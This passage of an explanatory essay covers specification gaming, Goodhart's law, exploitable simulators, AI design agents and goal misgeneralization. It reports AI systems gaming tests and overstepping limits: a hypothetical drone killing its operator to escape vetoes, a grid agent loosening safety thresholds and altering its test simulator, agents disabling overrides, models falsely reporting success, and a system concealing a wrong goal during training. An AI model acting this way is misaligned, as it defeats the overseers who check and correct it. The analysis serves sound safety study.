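A faulty simulator can cause the same kind of reversal even when the score is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that would score higher in the real world. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies. Even for a finite list of policies, there is no general guarantee that a useful simulator without reversals exists. Under a looser definition, though, the paper derives a limited planning horizon within which a simulator is safe to use.

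### What happens to the goods left out

Skalse and colleagues ask whether a harmful reversal exists, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, examine how much harm a machine can cause if it keeps optimising.

In the model, a person cares about L features of the world, and more of each is always better. The robot's score covers only some of them. The features share limited resources, so they cannot all increase without limit. Each feature also has a lowest possible level.

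They first prove that if the robot's search settles on a final state, every feature missing from the score ends at its lowest level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by reducing that feature a little and using the freed resources for something the score includes, so the search could not yet have finished. An air defence crew faces the same trade-off if time spent confirming what an aircraft is leaves less time to shoot it down. If only interceptions count, the highest-scoring schedule includes no time for confirmation.

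This may be acceptable if the omitted features matter little. The second theorem gives conditions under which it is not. Roughly, a world changed too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and the lowest level of an omitted feature must be low enough. The person's overall welfare then falls below any given level, whichever features the designers put in the score and whatever algorithm the robot uses. Welfare need not fall immediately. In an example about a content recommendation system, it rises at first, levels off and then falls as the system keeps improving its score.

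In the mathematics, losses can reach "any level one cares to name", but real losses are limited, since an interceptor cannot engage more civilian aircraft than there are. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises as far as it can and that nobody changes its objective. If the robot can keep the features omitted from its score unchanged, gains in a suitable score are real gains. If people can revise the objective or switch the robot off, the guarantee of harm no longer holds. The theorem is therefore most worrying for a machine that runs for a long time on a fixed score while nobody monitors what it uses up.

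### Why stronger search matters, and when it does not

An interceptor fires only when its certainty that a target is hostile passes some threshold. Suppose that an optimiser can choose any threshold and that ammunition is unlimited. In a test without civilians, lowering the threshold does not reduce the score. A weak search that compares only A and B will choose B, which is worth 440 points less than A to the air force. A thorough search will choose a system that fires at everything on the radar. If that system stops all 1,000 hostile targets, it gets a perfect test score. Outside the test, it also engages all 10,000 civilian tracks, so its true value is 1,000 − 100,000 = −99,000.

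Both searches used a specification with the same gap, but the stronger search did more damage because it found a design further from what the officers had in mind.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that when a badly specified objective leads to catastrophe, the cause is the machine's competence. A machine that acts at random is usually harmless, because extreme outcomes take skill to bring about. They imagine an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

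Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, designers would need to put an impractically large amount of information into an objective to make it safe for an extremely capable machine. One of these assumptions is very strong. It holds that the machine can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of outcomes but still none between groups. People's preferences are surely more regular than that. Someone who objects to shooting down an airliner will also object to shooting down a slightly different airliner, and to sinking a ferry. Marklund and colleagues also show that limited optimisation of a poor objective can still be useful.

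Searching harder can produce better designs even when the score is imperfect. For example, a simulator's score for each design might be the design's true quality plus an independent error, with quality and error following the same bell curve. If quality is measured in standard deviations above the average design, the best-scoring design out of 10 will have a true quality of about 1.1 on average. This rises to about 2.3 out of 1,000 designs and about 3.4 out of a million, even though error makes up half of the winning score on average in each case.

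But if very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, the top design is likely to be an ordinary one with a huge error in its favour. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind about Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes as benign the case where optimisation remains useful.

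The effect of errors in a score depends on how they relate to a design's true quality, as well as on their size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which the score is accurate for very good and very bad designs but erratic for middling ones. Hard selection then favours middling designs whose scores are too high by chance. In one case from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), true value falls faster when extreme errors are rarer, because of how the errors depend on the goal.

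Lowering the interceptor's engagement threshold raises both its test score and the number of wrong engagements, which the score leaves out. A stronger search for a high score therefore tends to produce more wrong engagements. It would make no difference if the score left out something unrelated, such as the colour of the paint. Engineers who know that their score is incomplete should ask whether the quickest way to raise it worsens something they left out.

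### The "rogue drone" of 2023

The best-known story about a weapon that earns points in ways its designers didn't intend is fictional. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's report, he described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator having the final say over each strike. The drone got points for destroying sites, and the operator sometimes told it not to destroy one, so it killed the operator. After its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* quotes the report at length.

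The Air Force denied running any such test. In a statement of 2 June, quoted in Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), it called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. According to the society's correction, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, the thought experiment came from outside the military. Hamilton still maintained that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

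So the story is evidence of nothing that any machine has done. It is still an argument, and it depends on several premises.

Suppose a drone earns one point for each site it destroys, whether or not its operator approves the strike. If it finds ten sites and the operator approves six, it earns six points by obeying and ten if nobody can stop it, so it gains four points by removing the operator. If only approved strikes earn points, the drone can earn nothing more without an operator, so it does better to keep the operator alive. But it could still gain points by making doubtful targets look hostile to the operator.

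The story also makes sense only if a "no" from the operator stops the drone from firing but the lack of an answer does not. If the drone needed a "go" to fire, killing the only person who could give one would be pointless. If it could fire against orders, it could ignore the operator and would have no reason to kill anyone. The War Zone similarly asked whether a system that required human approval for a strike could have been rewriting its own parameters.

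A drone learning by trial and error could learn to attack its operator without understanding what an operator is. It might hit the operator's position a few times by chance and score more points afterwards. But somebody must first have put the operator into the simulation as an object the drone could destroy, and made the vetoes stop when the drone destroyed it.

Even in such a simulation, the outcome would depend on the learning method. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses what learning systems do when a supervisor overrides their actions. Q-learning, a common method, values each action by assuming that the system will take the best available action next, without interference. In the long run it behaves as if overrides did not exist, so it gains nothing by disabling an off switch. Evolution strategies try variants of a policy and favour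 those with the highest total reward, which can include variants that dodge or disable the override. Sarsa, a method related to Q-learning, can go either way depending on how programmers adapt it to overrides. The paper's experiments agreed with this analysis.

Langlois and Everitt's result covers overrides that swap one action for another. If a veto instead sent the drone home, Q-learning would presumably learn to avoid it like any other loss of points. They also mention an earlier experiment in which a learning agent found ways to fool a learned filter meant to block its bad actions. Hamilton was therefore right that the outcome is possible, but too quick to say that nobody needs to run the experiment, because different methods would give different results and designers would want to know which methods lead to that outcome.

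The scenario also requires that the drone be able to attack its operator. The War Zone asked why the drone's designers would only deduct points for this when they could prevent it, for example with a geofence, which limits where a system may operate. If the drone cannot release a weapon near its own base, it cannot kill an operator there, regardless of how it is scored.

The last premise, that a penalty only moves the problem elsewhere, is not true of penalties in general. It is true of the one in the story, which covered one way of silencing the operator and left others open. After comparing the two handwritten programs, Osei trained a robot on the sensor's score alone, and it learned to hide dirt and delivered none. Osei then trained another with a penalty for every piece of dirt it hid or was still carrying at the end. This robot hid nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, though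 it was still carrying a third when time ran out.

Osei's penalty worked because it applied to exactly the dirt that improved the sensor's reading without reaching the bin. Osei also gave the robot examples of proper cleaning, without which it might not have discovered the longer route to the bin. A comparable rule for the drone would penalise any loss of the operator's ability to stop it, whether because the operator was dead, the tower was destroyed or the drone was out of radio range. But Osei could write an exact penalty because the simulated house offered only two ways to cheat. A designer who does not know all the ways to cheat cannot be sure that a penalty covers them.

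### What testing would and would not reveal

Engineers can reply that they test their systems and would notice such behaviour. This is a good reply, and the drone story supports it, since the trainers discover both attacks in simulation before anyone is hurt. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) treats reward hacking as an everyday engineering problem and advises engineers to record how well a system does its real task separately from its reward. Researchers discovered that the combat agents relied on a built-in script by examining the agents' behaviour. Skalse and colleagues accept that, up to 2022, people could usually avoid reward hacking in practice if they took some care.

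Testing is good at finding a gap that shows up often, occurs in conditions the engineers have included, and affects something they measure. B wrongly engages 1 civilian track in 200, so a test with 1,000 civilian tracks would miss the problem less than 1% of the time. A test with only 100 would show no wrong engagements about 61% of the time, and the engineers might conclude that B was safe. They would need about 30,000 civilian tracks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one wrong engagement by A.

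No number of trials helps if they all omit the relevant quantity. Testing against a million hostile targets would only make the air force more confident in B. Repeating the trials in a simulator with the same fault as the one used to choose the design would not help either. Flying the system against real targets could expose that fault, but only if the flights included the conditions that the simulator got wrong.

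A system that is still learning may also pass its early tests without gaming them. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, until the system found a new way to score and the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Tests from before the collapse would have given engineers good reason to trust the proxy, so a pass is weak evidence of what a longer or stronger search will find.

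When a test exposes a gap, engineers can usually close it. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can patch an objective against any failure they know about, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. This is a serious problem for a system whose first failure could kill people, but much less serious for a design program whose proposals go to an engineer, provided that the engineer checks for things the score leaves out. For the interceptor, the engineer would need to include airliners in the test.

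## What happens when a program does the designing

The two interceptors are hypothetical, but in 1981 a program designed a real entry for a war game tournament. Engineers now use AI agents in a similar way to design parts of real machines. In both cases, a program proposes a design, a simulation scores it, and the program tries to improve on it.

### Eurisko's fleet

Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford University, had a program called Eurisko design a fleet for a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game he had never played. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on up to 100 warships, and each ship required about fifty decisions about things like armour, engines and guns. Lenat took the fleet to San Mateo, California, on the Fourth of July weekend (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*).

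Lenat first gave Eurisko descriptions of 146 concepts from the game, from acceleration to particular kinds of gun. Each had a worth rating of up to 1,000. Eurisko designed a fleet, fought a simulated battle with it, analysed the result, changed the fleet and fought again. At first the changes were random. When one kind of change kept helping, the program turned it into a rule of thumb, such as "smaller ships are better", and used the rule to choose later changes. It also revised the concepts' ratings. Energy guns fell from 500 to 100 because ships could easily carry enough armour to resist them.

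The program ran at night for weeks and went through about 10,000 battles. In the mornings Lenat read the results, encouraged the most promising ideas and removed mistakes. He later split the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko". By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, but he caught faulty rules that would have wasted a lot of its time, and neither could have won alone.

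Most players brought about twenty lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Lenat brought 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with many small weapons. His fleet lost more ships than it destroyed in each exchange of fire, but it had enough to absorb the losses. In the first battle it lost 50 ships and sank 19 of the opponent's 20. Lenat's fleet also had a tiny unarmed vessel that was almost impossible to hit. The idea came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round when the rest of its fleet had gone. The fleet also included a ship designed only to destroy lifeboats, in case a rival had the same idea.

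The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and published the final version only a week or so before the tournament, which would not have been long enough to develop the first fleet. Lenat won again, which Johnson attributes to rules of thumb general enough to apply to the new game. The organisers said they would end the tournaments if he won a third time, so he did not enter again.

Johnson describes a contest to pick a national champion, but *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's blog post, lists three national tournaments that year with three winners and no play-off. It also says that the runner-up in San Mateo had a similar fleet of many armoured ships, without Lenat's specialised ones. If that is right, a human player could come up with the main idea too. Both accounts give Lenat's fleet 96 ships, and the blog's list shows that 89 of them were hollowed-out asteroids, which the rules made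 cheap. The make-up of the 1982 fleet is much less certain, because the blogger could not find a list of its ships and reports only that they were numerous, fast and unarmoured, almost the opposite of the first fleet. People who talk about "Eurisko's fleet" often do not say which one they mean.

Eurisko's 1981 win is good evidence that a search can exploit the rules of a simulated war. Asteroid hulls were cheap and missiles never ran out, and a fleet built around those facts beat fleets built around big guns. But the win is not evidence that such a fleet would win a real war, because Eurisko practised under the same rules that decided the tournament and so avoided the gap between simulation and reality that weapon designers always face.

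The win is also weak evidence of how clever the program was. A forum post, *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, suggests that the win may reveal more about the game. If the make-up of the fleets largely decided each battle, anyone who simulated enough battles might have found a winning fleet. This is hard to check because Lenat never released Eurisko's code. The fleet also didn't cross any limit Lenat had set. He wanted to win, and the fleet was legal, though the organisers disliked it.

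Eurisko came closer to defeating its maker's purpose during one run, when Lenat saw that the worth score of a new rule of thumb kept rising even though the rule did nothing useful. The rule found the concepts with the highest worth and listed itself as their creator, so it received credit for them. This is specification gaming, and Lenat found it by looking at what the rule did instead of trusting its score.

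### The Elite Dangerous weapons of 2016

In 2016, players of the online space game Elite Dangerous met computer-controlled ships carrying weapons that the developers had never made. The community manager at the game's studio, Frontier Developments, wrote that a networking fault appeared to have let the ships merge the statistics of different weapons, producing, for example, a rail gun that fired as fast as a pulse laser. A recent update had also given these ships upgraded weapons, which made the combinations worse, and the studio removed the upgrades while it worked on a fix. Some news outlets reported in headlines that the game's AI had invented super weapons.

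According to the developer, a software fault gave the ships weapons their makers had not intended. No program was searching for better weapons, scoring the ones that appeared or keeping the deadliest, so the incident is not evidence of what an AI designer would do.

### A present-day design loop

MADA, the fusion design assistant at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, uses language models where Eurisko used rules of thumb. Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing*, describe a typical cycle:

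1. A scientist states the objective, the quantities that may vary and the limits on them, in ordinary language.
2. One agent builds a mesh, which divides the object into small cells so that a computer can calculate the physics in each.
3. A second agent proposes a batch of candidate designs.
4. A third agent sends the candidates to a supercomputer for simulation and keeps track of the jobs.
5. The second agent scores the results, ranks the candidates and proposes the next batch.
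6. The cycle repeats until the scientist ends it or the search meets a stopping rule.

One test aimed to stop a heavy fluid from mixing with a lighter one, a problem that can ruin a fusion experiment. The score was the average of 4α(1 − α) over the region, where α is the share of heavy fluid at each point. It is 0 if the fluids stay apart and 1 if they mix evenly, so lower was better. MADA ran 200 simulations across ten variables, and the best scored 0.0244. The two leading designs started from different patterns of ripples between the fluids. MADA proposed refining each design and also combining each one's ripples with the other's remaining settings. The best design overall scored 0.0179 and came from a study of one of these swaps, which used only 60 runs out of 1,800.

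People had to approve each follow-up study before it started. The team added these checkpoints because earlier, fully autonomous agents had wasted computing time on badly conceived runs, not because it feared what the agents might do. The checkpoints also give a person the chance to stop a bad idea. MADA's agents are further limited to a fixed set of tools instead of running arbitrary code. Shachar and colleagues introduced this restriction in the first version to make the system reliable.

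Choosing the objective is still a matter of judgement. Shachar and colleagues warn that maximising the energy from a fusion capsule may produce a design that stops working if anything is slightly off. They advise designers to compare several plausible objectives. A person who approves each batch but never questions the objective would not be making that comparison.

### Fixing the limits in advance

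In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a small tube of metal struts that holds open a narrowed blood vessel. People did a great deal of work before the search for a better design, but none during it. A stent strains most at the bends between its struts, so the team scored each design by the strain that only a tenth of its 60 bends exceeded. The new stent had to stay as wide inside as the original, shorten no more as it expanded and use no more metal.

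For each candidate, the model wrote a file that could set about 1,650 values describing the stent's shape. Conventional software checked the file against the building rules, constructed the shape, simulated its expansion and scored it. The model then used the strain at every bend to write its next candidates. It was limited to 15 simulations, including one of the original stent, and each took about two hours. Its best design lowered the score by 32%. Tosca, a commercial shape optimiser, lowered it by 10% from the same start with the same number of simulations. The model worked on the stent only twice, so nobody knows how much the result would vary.

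Before the run, the team closed four loopholes in the scoring. One was that a longer stent could score better on percentage shortening without being any better. The original stent is 39 mm long and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.4%, but a 41 mm stent that shortened by the same amount would score 3.2%. This was a real risk because in early trials the model had lengthened the stent in two of the three answers it gave when it knew what the part was. The team therefore set the limit in millimetres. They also counted any design that crashed the simulation as one of the 15 attempts, so that no method could gain by breaking the software.

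The team also did not let the model set up the simulation. In a side experiment, six language models wrote their own simulations of a simple bar whose best shape was already known. Most did this correctly in most sessions, but the weakest accepted simulations that measured the wrong thing, then reported success. The final report alone would have misled a reviewer.

### The simulator gap

The two-hour simulation of the stent leaves out the step in which a surgeon's team squeezes it onto a balloon, and it does not model damage to the metal. Starostina and colleagues ran one of the model's earlier designs through a fuller simulation that includes both. The design was 25% better than the original in the two-hour simulation and 14% better in the fuller one. In the fuller simulation, its most damaged spot also had 63% less damage than the original's. Some of the difference between the 25% and 14%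 figures may be because the two simulations used different magnesium alloys.

The fuller simulation also showed drawbacks that the score did not measure. Because the design spread strain away from the worst bends, 8.6% of its metal passed the threshold for serious damage, compared with 7.0% in the original. It needed about 16% more force to squeeze onto the balloon, and some of its bends touched when it was fully squeezed. The model had lowered the score, as it was asked to, but the working simulation could not show what happened in a step that it left out.

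Engineers often add another approximation by using a *surrogate*, a fast model that imitates a slow simulation. Menon and colleagues used a neural network trained on 1,024 full simulations. It takes about 10 milliseconds to predict a result that would otherwise take half an hour. Its average error was below 5% on designs not used in its training, but it may be much less accurate on designs unlike its training examples, and a search for extreme scores can easily lead to such designs. The team recommends searching with the surrogate and then checking the best candidates in the full simulation. This exposes designs the surrogate overrates, but not good designs it underrates, because those are never checked.

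### How well agents design

The stent project is a success that its makers chose to publish, so testing agents on a fixed set of tasks gives a better idea of what they can usually do. *PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) has 26 design tasks, mainly for devices that guide and sort light. In 16 of them the agent had to find its own design, and in the other 10 it had to rebuild a published device. The team tested 11 combinations of AI model and agent software.

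Each task had a quantity J to minimise and a reference value c, and a valid design scored

S = 1 / (1 + J/c)

A design that matched the reference scored 0.5, and an invalid one scored 0. GPT-6 Astra had the best average, 0.474. To pass a task, a design had to be valid and reach at least 95% of every performance target. Three of the combinations tied for the highest pass rate, 19.2%, or 5 tasks out of 26.

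Of the 176 final designs for the open-ended tasks, 70 (39.8%) were invalid, though the stronger models mostly avoided this problem. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, produced a valid design for all 16 tasks, but only two met their targets. Valid designs that miss their targets are a fairly reassuring kind of failure for a weapons laboratory, because an evaluation against the targets would catch them. Gemini 4 Argon's failures are more worrying, because in half of its sessions that the team reviewed, the agent had not checked its design adequately.

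The stent task was easier in one respect because the model started with a working part and only had to improve it. Most combinations in the benchmark were tried only once on each task, so small differences between them mean little. The tasks don't directly test the design of missiles or warheads, but the results make it hard to believe that an agent can now reliably turn any engineering specification into a finished machine.

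### Passing without designing

Even a high pass rate may show little about an agent's ability to design. *NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) presents tasks in which agents design instruments for neutron beams and a physics simulator grades the result. Ding and Do, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, tried to pass the tasks without using an AI model. They submitted one fixed answer to every task, wrote simple rules that copied numbers from the instructions, and tried each task's solution on all the others. Four of their task designs failed this check.

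After training on one of the four, a small language model passed 98.7% of new tasks, up from 18.0%. Ding and Do then found that the instructions stated the two limits that mattered, and that a rule that copied them passed 96.3%. The model may have learned some physics, but its score is not evidence that it did.

In another problem, the goal was to get as much scattered signal as possible onto a detector. A small block, the beamstop, was supposed to keep the direct beam off the detector. Opening the instrument's pinholes as wide as they would go let the beam leak around the block, and the score counted the leak as signal. This design passed 8 of 25 tasks, once with 11,992 times the target. Of the 35 best designs stored by the researchers' own search, 22 turned out to rely on leaks. A more accurate simulator would not have helped, because the simulator had calculated the beam correctly and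 the fault was in what the score counted.

Across the four rejected designs, the share of tasks that needed no real design ranged from about a quarter to nearly all. These figures come from tasks that failed an inspection at one laboratory, so they do not measure how common the problem is in engineering. They do show that even people who know the physics well can write a flawed scoring rule that looks sound.

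Ding and Do replaced the copied-limits task with one whose targets came from a hidden design. The best fixed answer passed only 4.0% of the new tasks. Training raised the small model's pass rate from 11.3% to 76.7%, and leading models passed 98% or 99% without special training. These results show real skill, but the layout was fixed and the agent chose only three numbers. When the researchers regraded the small model's passing designs with fresh random numbers in the simulator, a fifth of them failed at least once.

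### Discoveries and exploits

The search that finds a leak around a beamstop can also find something valuable. Dharna and colleagues argue this from 26 cases, two of which involve real hardware. The scientists involved recounted 16 of the cases for the first time.

In the first, published in 2002, two researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. They withheld capacitors, the parts that normally set the rhythm. The search arranged transistors on a real circuit board, and the score rewarded a steady signal at 25,000 cycles a second. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its output was not steady. The search had built a radio that used the tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals were stable enough to look right over the two milliseconds that the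 test sampled.

The second case, from 2022, is a neural network that controlled a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. Physicists had spent years refining their own controllers and doubted that a neural network could match them. The network held the plasma stable for two seconds, partly by using magnetic coils meant for a different purpose. The physicists were impressed but asked the team that trained it never to use this method again, because it put a heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The team retrained the network without access to those coils, and it still succeeded.

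The radio was useless as an oscillator, while the controller found a new method that broke a limit nobody had written down, though any engineer at the tokamak would have known not to use those coils that way. The controller came close to exceeding its limits in scope as well as in method, because it used equipment the engineers meant for something else. But they had given it access to the coils, and removing that access solved the problem. A penalty for strain might also have worked if somebody had thought of it.

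These cases prove that such things happen and are detailed enough to show how, but they cannot show how often. Dharna and colleagues looked for surprises, and nobody counted the searches that produced an ordinary bracket. An engineer would need that count to decide how much to worry about the next design.

### What physical tests catch

Building a design and testing it is the only direct way to measure the gap between a simulation and the world. A physical test includes every force and material property that affects the object, whether or not a programmer thought of it. It would also reveal whether an agent had exploited a bug in the simulator, because the real object would not benefit from it. Momeni and colleagues accept that a design that passes their simulated tests may be hard to manufacture or behave differently in an experiment.

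A physical test can still measure the wrong thing. The radio passed its test because of the room it was in. The two-millisecond sample covered only 50 cycles of a signal at 25,000 cycles a second. A longer sample, or a test in a building with no computers, would probably have exposed the circuit. An engineer who has only a score to go on should therefore vary the surroundings as well as repeat the trial.

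A short test can also miss slow damage. Two seconds of stable plasma gave no sign that the coils might break after many more runs. The physicists saw that danger because they knew the machine.

As with the interceptors, finding rare faults takes many trials, often more than a programme can afford. Aires Tide dropped two vehicles, and two flights have only about a 2% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in one flight in a hundred.

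## Learned capabilities and the limits placed on them

Engineers can inspect a test vehicle's drawings as well as drop it from a balloon, but there are no such drawings for the AI model that helps them design it. The model's developers know what they trained it on, but they have to test it to find out what it can do and which of their limits it stays within.

### Abilities that nobody wrote

Stuxnet's programmers wrote its abilities instruction by instruction. Someone reading the code could establish that the worm damages one kind of industrial equipment and that it cannot play chess. Such programs still surprise people, for the reasons Turing gave, but a reader can examine code in which each part does a particular job.

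A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, and nobody can point to the number that lets it write a sonnet or find a bug. A developer who wants to know whether the model can do something usually has to test it. Success shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails might still succeed with clearer instructions, better tools or more attempts.

Training a model for one skill often brings others, because the model uses the same parameters for many tasks. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Being able to add helps it predict the last line of a worked sum, and being able to spot a programmer's mistake helps it predict the correction, so nobody has to teach it addition or debugging separately. Later training in one skill can also strengthen another that relies on the same knowledge. For example, repairing a flaw in a program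 and attacking the program through that flaw both require noticing it and understanding what it allows.

This overlap makes it hard to train only the defensive skill. Anthropic describes research on a method that puts knowledge with both harmful and harmless uses in separate modules that developers can switch off. The method will presumably work best for specialised facts that few other tasks require. Skill at reading code is much harder to isolate, because almost everything a programmer wants from the model depends on it.

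### Sudden abilities and the choice of measure

An *emergent capability* is a learned capability that the developers did not train for separately or did not predict. Researchers have argued mostly about prediction. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the small models would not have predicted it. In one of the paper's dozens of examples, smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of short sums, and scores rose sharply only at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If such jumps are real, a developer who tests a small model may get no warning of what a larger one will do.

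Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer.

Steady improvement can look like a sudden leap when only fully correct answers count. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent. It gets all ten digits of a ten-digit answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's sums by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement looked smooth. They also made image-processing networks appear to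 gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

Later work supports a position between these two views. Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some abilities appear only once a model's prediction error in training falls below a certain level, even under smoother measures of performance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of the same small networks from different random starting points, and only some copies learned a given task. The odds of learning it changed gradually with size, but someone who trained one network of each size could easily see a jump.

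Schaeffer and colleagues make a good case that many jumps in capability are predictable if researchers measure the right thing, but predictable jumps can still do harm. A ten-step attack on a computer fails if even one step goes wrong, so its defenders care about complete attacks, and those may become common quite suddenly. A developer who has tracked success at each step has some warning.

### Where Claude Mythos Preview's skill came from

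In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the improvements that help the model repair flaws also help it exploit them.

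Carlini and his co-authors work at Anthropic, so they are in a good position to know, and their explanation is plausible. It is good evidence that Anthropic did not set out to build a specialist in attacks. But the word "explicitly" leaves open whether the model had other relevant training. Training in programming can include a lot of practice at fixing bugs, and outsiders cannot see how much of that practice involved security.

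Mythos Preview had scored close to the maximum on many existing tests, and a model can pass a test on an old flaw by recalling the published solution. The team therefore had to test it in a fairly open way, by having it look for unknown flaws in real software. It found thousands that it rated serious, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Human experts reviewed 198 of its reports and gave the same severity rating in 89% of them.

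Whether anyone could have predicted this depends partly on the measure. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned a set of known browser flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In a wider test on open-source programs, the number of crashes of the two mildest kinds rose from roughly 250 to 595, while cases of complete control rose from none to ten. Schaeffer and colleagues would expect this pattern of steady progress on the easy measure and an apparent leap on the hard one.

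*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. According to The Decoder, the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. That raises the implied growth over a year from about 2.8 times to about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, and it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump. A forecaster could therefore have expected better attacks from the next models, but would probably have misjudged the size of the improvement.

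### A wrong goal from a correct reward

Samuel gave his checkers program its goal, but a modern system can learn its goal, and it can learn the wrong one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the title term for cases in which a system competently pursues an unwanted goal that led to good results in training but leads to bad ones in new situations. They stress that this can happen even when the specification is correct.

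*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an example that researchers at Google DeepMind came across by accident. An agent in a simulated landscape earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert that knew the order moved around the same landscape, and the agent learned to follow it and did well. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed that one too, and steadily lost points. It could observe the losses, but they no longer changed what it had learned because training was over.

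In the new conditions, the agent still found its way around, kept track of its guide and reached the spheres, but it used these skills to follow the guide rather than to visit the spheres in order.

Nobody could have cured this by writing a better reward. Call the two rules F, for following the guide, and O, for visiting the spheres in the correct order. In every training episode e the guide was right, so both rules led to the same spheres in the same order, and

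R(F, e) = R(O, e)

for the actual reward R. The same equation holds for any other reward that depends only on which spheres the agent visits and when. The designers could have described the correct order in much more detail, and training would still have had no reason to prefer O.

The designers could have fixed this by changing the training, for instance by including guides who made mistakes, so that F earned less than O in those episodes. They would also have needed to suspect that the agent was learning to follow. If the training conditions count as part of the specification, this change improves it in one sense, but it corrects nothing in what the designers said they wanted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes another group's agent, which was trained on a video game and rewarded only for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the end of the level because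 the coin had been there in training.

The problem can affect language models as well as agents that learn from rewards. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked examples of evaluating simple expressions like x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns, whose values the model was supposed to ask for before answering. When an expression contained only known numbers, Gopher still asked at least one question, such as "What's 6?" The examples were consistent both with asking only for unknown values and with always asking a question before answering.

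*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that judges how good those results are. Better predictions will help if the system fails because it predicts poorly, but they may do harm if it fails because it judges results by the wrong standard, since it will plan more skilfully towards the wrong goal. For example, a better camera would help a drone that attacks friendly vehicles because it cannot see well, but it would cause a drone that has learned to attack a certain colour of paint to hit more friendly vehicles of that colour.

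These experiments answer Samuel on one point by showing that training can give a system a goal that nobody wrote down, which is one way a machine could go beyond its designers' purposes. But the goals were very simple, and the systems were small or old. Shah and colleagues said in 2022 that they would welcome research on how likely such failures are in practice. They also described a hypothetical future system that has a wrong goal and knows its developers would penalise it for showing this. In training, it would behave just like a system with the right goal. This possibility is a sound reason not to treat good behaviour in training as proof of a good goal, but it does not show how often training would produce such a system.

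### Trained limits and enforced limits

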